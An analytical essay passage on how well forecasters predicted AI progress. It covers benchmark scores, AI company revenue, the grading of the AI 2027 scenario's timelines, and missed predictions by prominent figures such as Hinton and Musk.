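Forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Some argued that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve, and that companies were working hard on this test in particular. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound and isn't sure why the score stopped at 81%.

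Revenue was the biggest surprise. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. The three companies' actual revenue was about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024, and many forecasters expected it to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Forecasters were also overconfident about revenue. When they gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, it did so only 58% of the time.

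### How fast is *AI 2027* coming true?

*AI 2027* gives dated figures for many quantities, so its writers can compare its timeline with what happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculates a "pace of progress" for each figure, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading companies reach $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so the pace was about a third.

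In February 2026 the overall pace was roughly 65%, averaged across categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%, and their median was 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider these worse measures. By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70 to 90%, depending on which figures they counted and how they combined them.

Part of the apparent rise may come from a change in what they counted. In August they dropped the older predictions, including the scenario's benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85%, but it reached only 74.5%.

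In the scenario, AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 32 months, until the end of 2027, and at 75% it would take 28 months, until August 2027. Both dates assume that the pace won't change. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, which moved their date to mid-2028.

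In September 2026, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, more than the $38 billion the scenario predicted for its largest AI company. As of February, the 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the project's published graph, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 had only the graph to go by, so 0.66 seems the fairer measure.

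According to Lifland and colleagues, the scenario was furthest off on public attention to AI, which did not increase in the survey they had chosen to measure it. Forecasters in Epoch AI's study of 2025 made the same mistake, so people who follow AI closely may tend to overestimate how much others will notice it. The scenario's "China Wakes Up" section has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which also seems not to have happened. AI companies' security is probably worse than the scenario assumed.

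Uplift, the speed-up that AI gives researchers, had a pace of only 17% in February. Someone who appears to be one of the scenario's writers explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the writers had since lowered their estimate of uplift in April 2025, when the scenario begins. They had therefore misjudged the starting point more than the rate of growth. That is still a serious error, because the scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up its own development.

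The project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had made a good forecast in 2021, when he described AI's progress year by year up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the first four years. Scott Alexander, who made that judgement, helped write *AI 2027*, so he is hardly independent. The most important predictions in *AI 2027*, about automated research and superintelligence, are for 2027, so nobody can grade them yet.

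### Predictions that came too early

Some prominent people have predicted faster AI progress than has occurred. AI Forecast Ledger tracks 11 well-known predictions about AI. Five had been resolved by September 2026, and of those, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 had come true.

Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists is the oldest of the four misses. The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. The Ledger grades Hinton on employment, not on how well AI reads scans.

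Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025. That forecast also failed, since GPT-5, released that year, scored well below a well-educated adult on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

The Ledger counts two other company leaders' predictions for 2025 as misses. Sam Altman had said that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Dario Amodei had said that AI would soon write 90% of code. Both were partly right. Agents that acted as personal assistants struggled to find users, as *AI 2027* had predicted, but by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was earning over $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Amodei's figure may have been more accurate for AI companies' own code than for code in general.

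Todd judges company leaders less harshly. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18. The Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, so both assessments can be right. Musk's prediction fails even by Todd's rule, because a year after his deadline AI still can't do many office jobs to an employer's standard.

Neither record is a fair sample. The Ledger covers the most prominent predictions, and, as in the older collections, those with early dates are the first to fail. Todd looked mainly at benchmarks and revenue, where AI has done especially well.

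Cautious forecasters were right about the economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This is compatible with the surprising growth in revenue, because $100 billion a year is only about 0.3% of the American economy. People were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% that most forecasters expected but still a small share. Small effects so far are weak evidence that human-level AI is far off, since adoption takes time.

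### What a good record on benchmarks is worth

Being good at predicting benchmark scores doesn't make someone good at predicting human-level AI. Epoch AI compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. On the benchmark questions, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second 0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a difference that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time. The 2022 tournament also showed no link between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risks, including AI risk.

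One explanation is that to date human-level AI, a forecaster has to judge both how fast AI will improve on tests and how much of what people can do the tests leave out. Forecasters who agree on the first can still give different dates because they disagree on the second. Epoch AI gives Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil as an example. Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031, and Erdil expects the automation of remote work around 2045. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal. If both expect the same scores, we can't use those scores to tell which of them is right.

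Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, criticises people who keep asking for a harder test. Twenty years ago, he writes, even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that AI solving a Millennium Prize problem would be the time to panic. Now some people say they never doubted AI could do it, and name a different test. His complaint is fair when applied to anyone who set that test and then dropped it. But the episode also supports Erdil's argument. AI solved the problem while still failing at ordinary tasks from Epoch's office, so the problem was a poor test of general ability.

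Revenue is a better reply, because customers pay for useful work. Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. If that were right, revenue should have fallen behind the optimists' forecasts while test scores kept up. In 2025 revenue was almost twice what a very optimistic group expected, while most scores were close to the forecasts. This is evidence that benchmarks measure something useful. It doesn't show that AI is close to doing all cognitive work, since a few kinds of work, such as programming, could account for much of the revenue.

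The tournament gives some reason to trust AI experts over superforecasters on AI. The experts' probability for the Olympiad result was 3.7 times the superforecasters', and they also gave higher probabilities to the actual results on three tests of language models. Multiplying the four ratios makes the results 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That greatly exaggerates the evidence, because the same rapid improvement in language models led to all four results. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

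One of the tournament's remaining questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. In 2022 the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.
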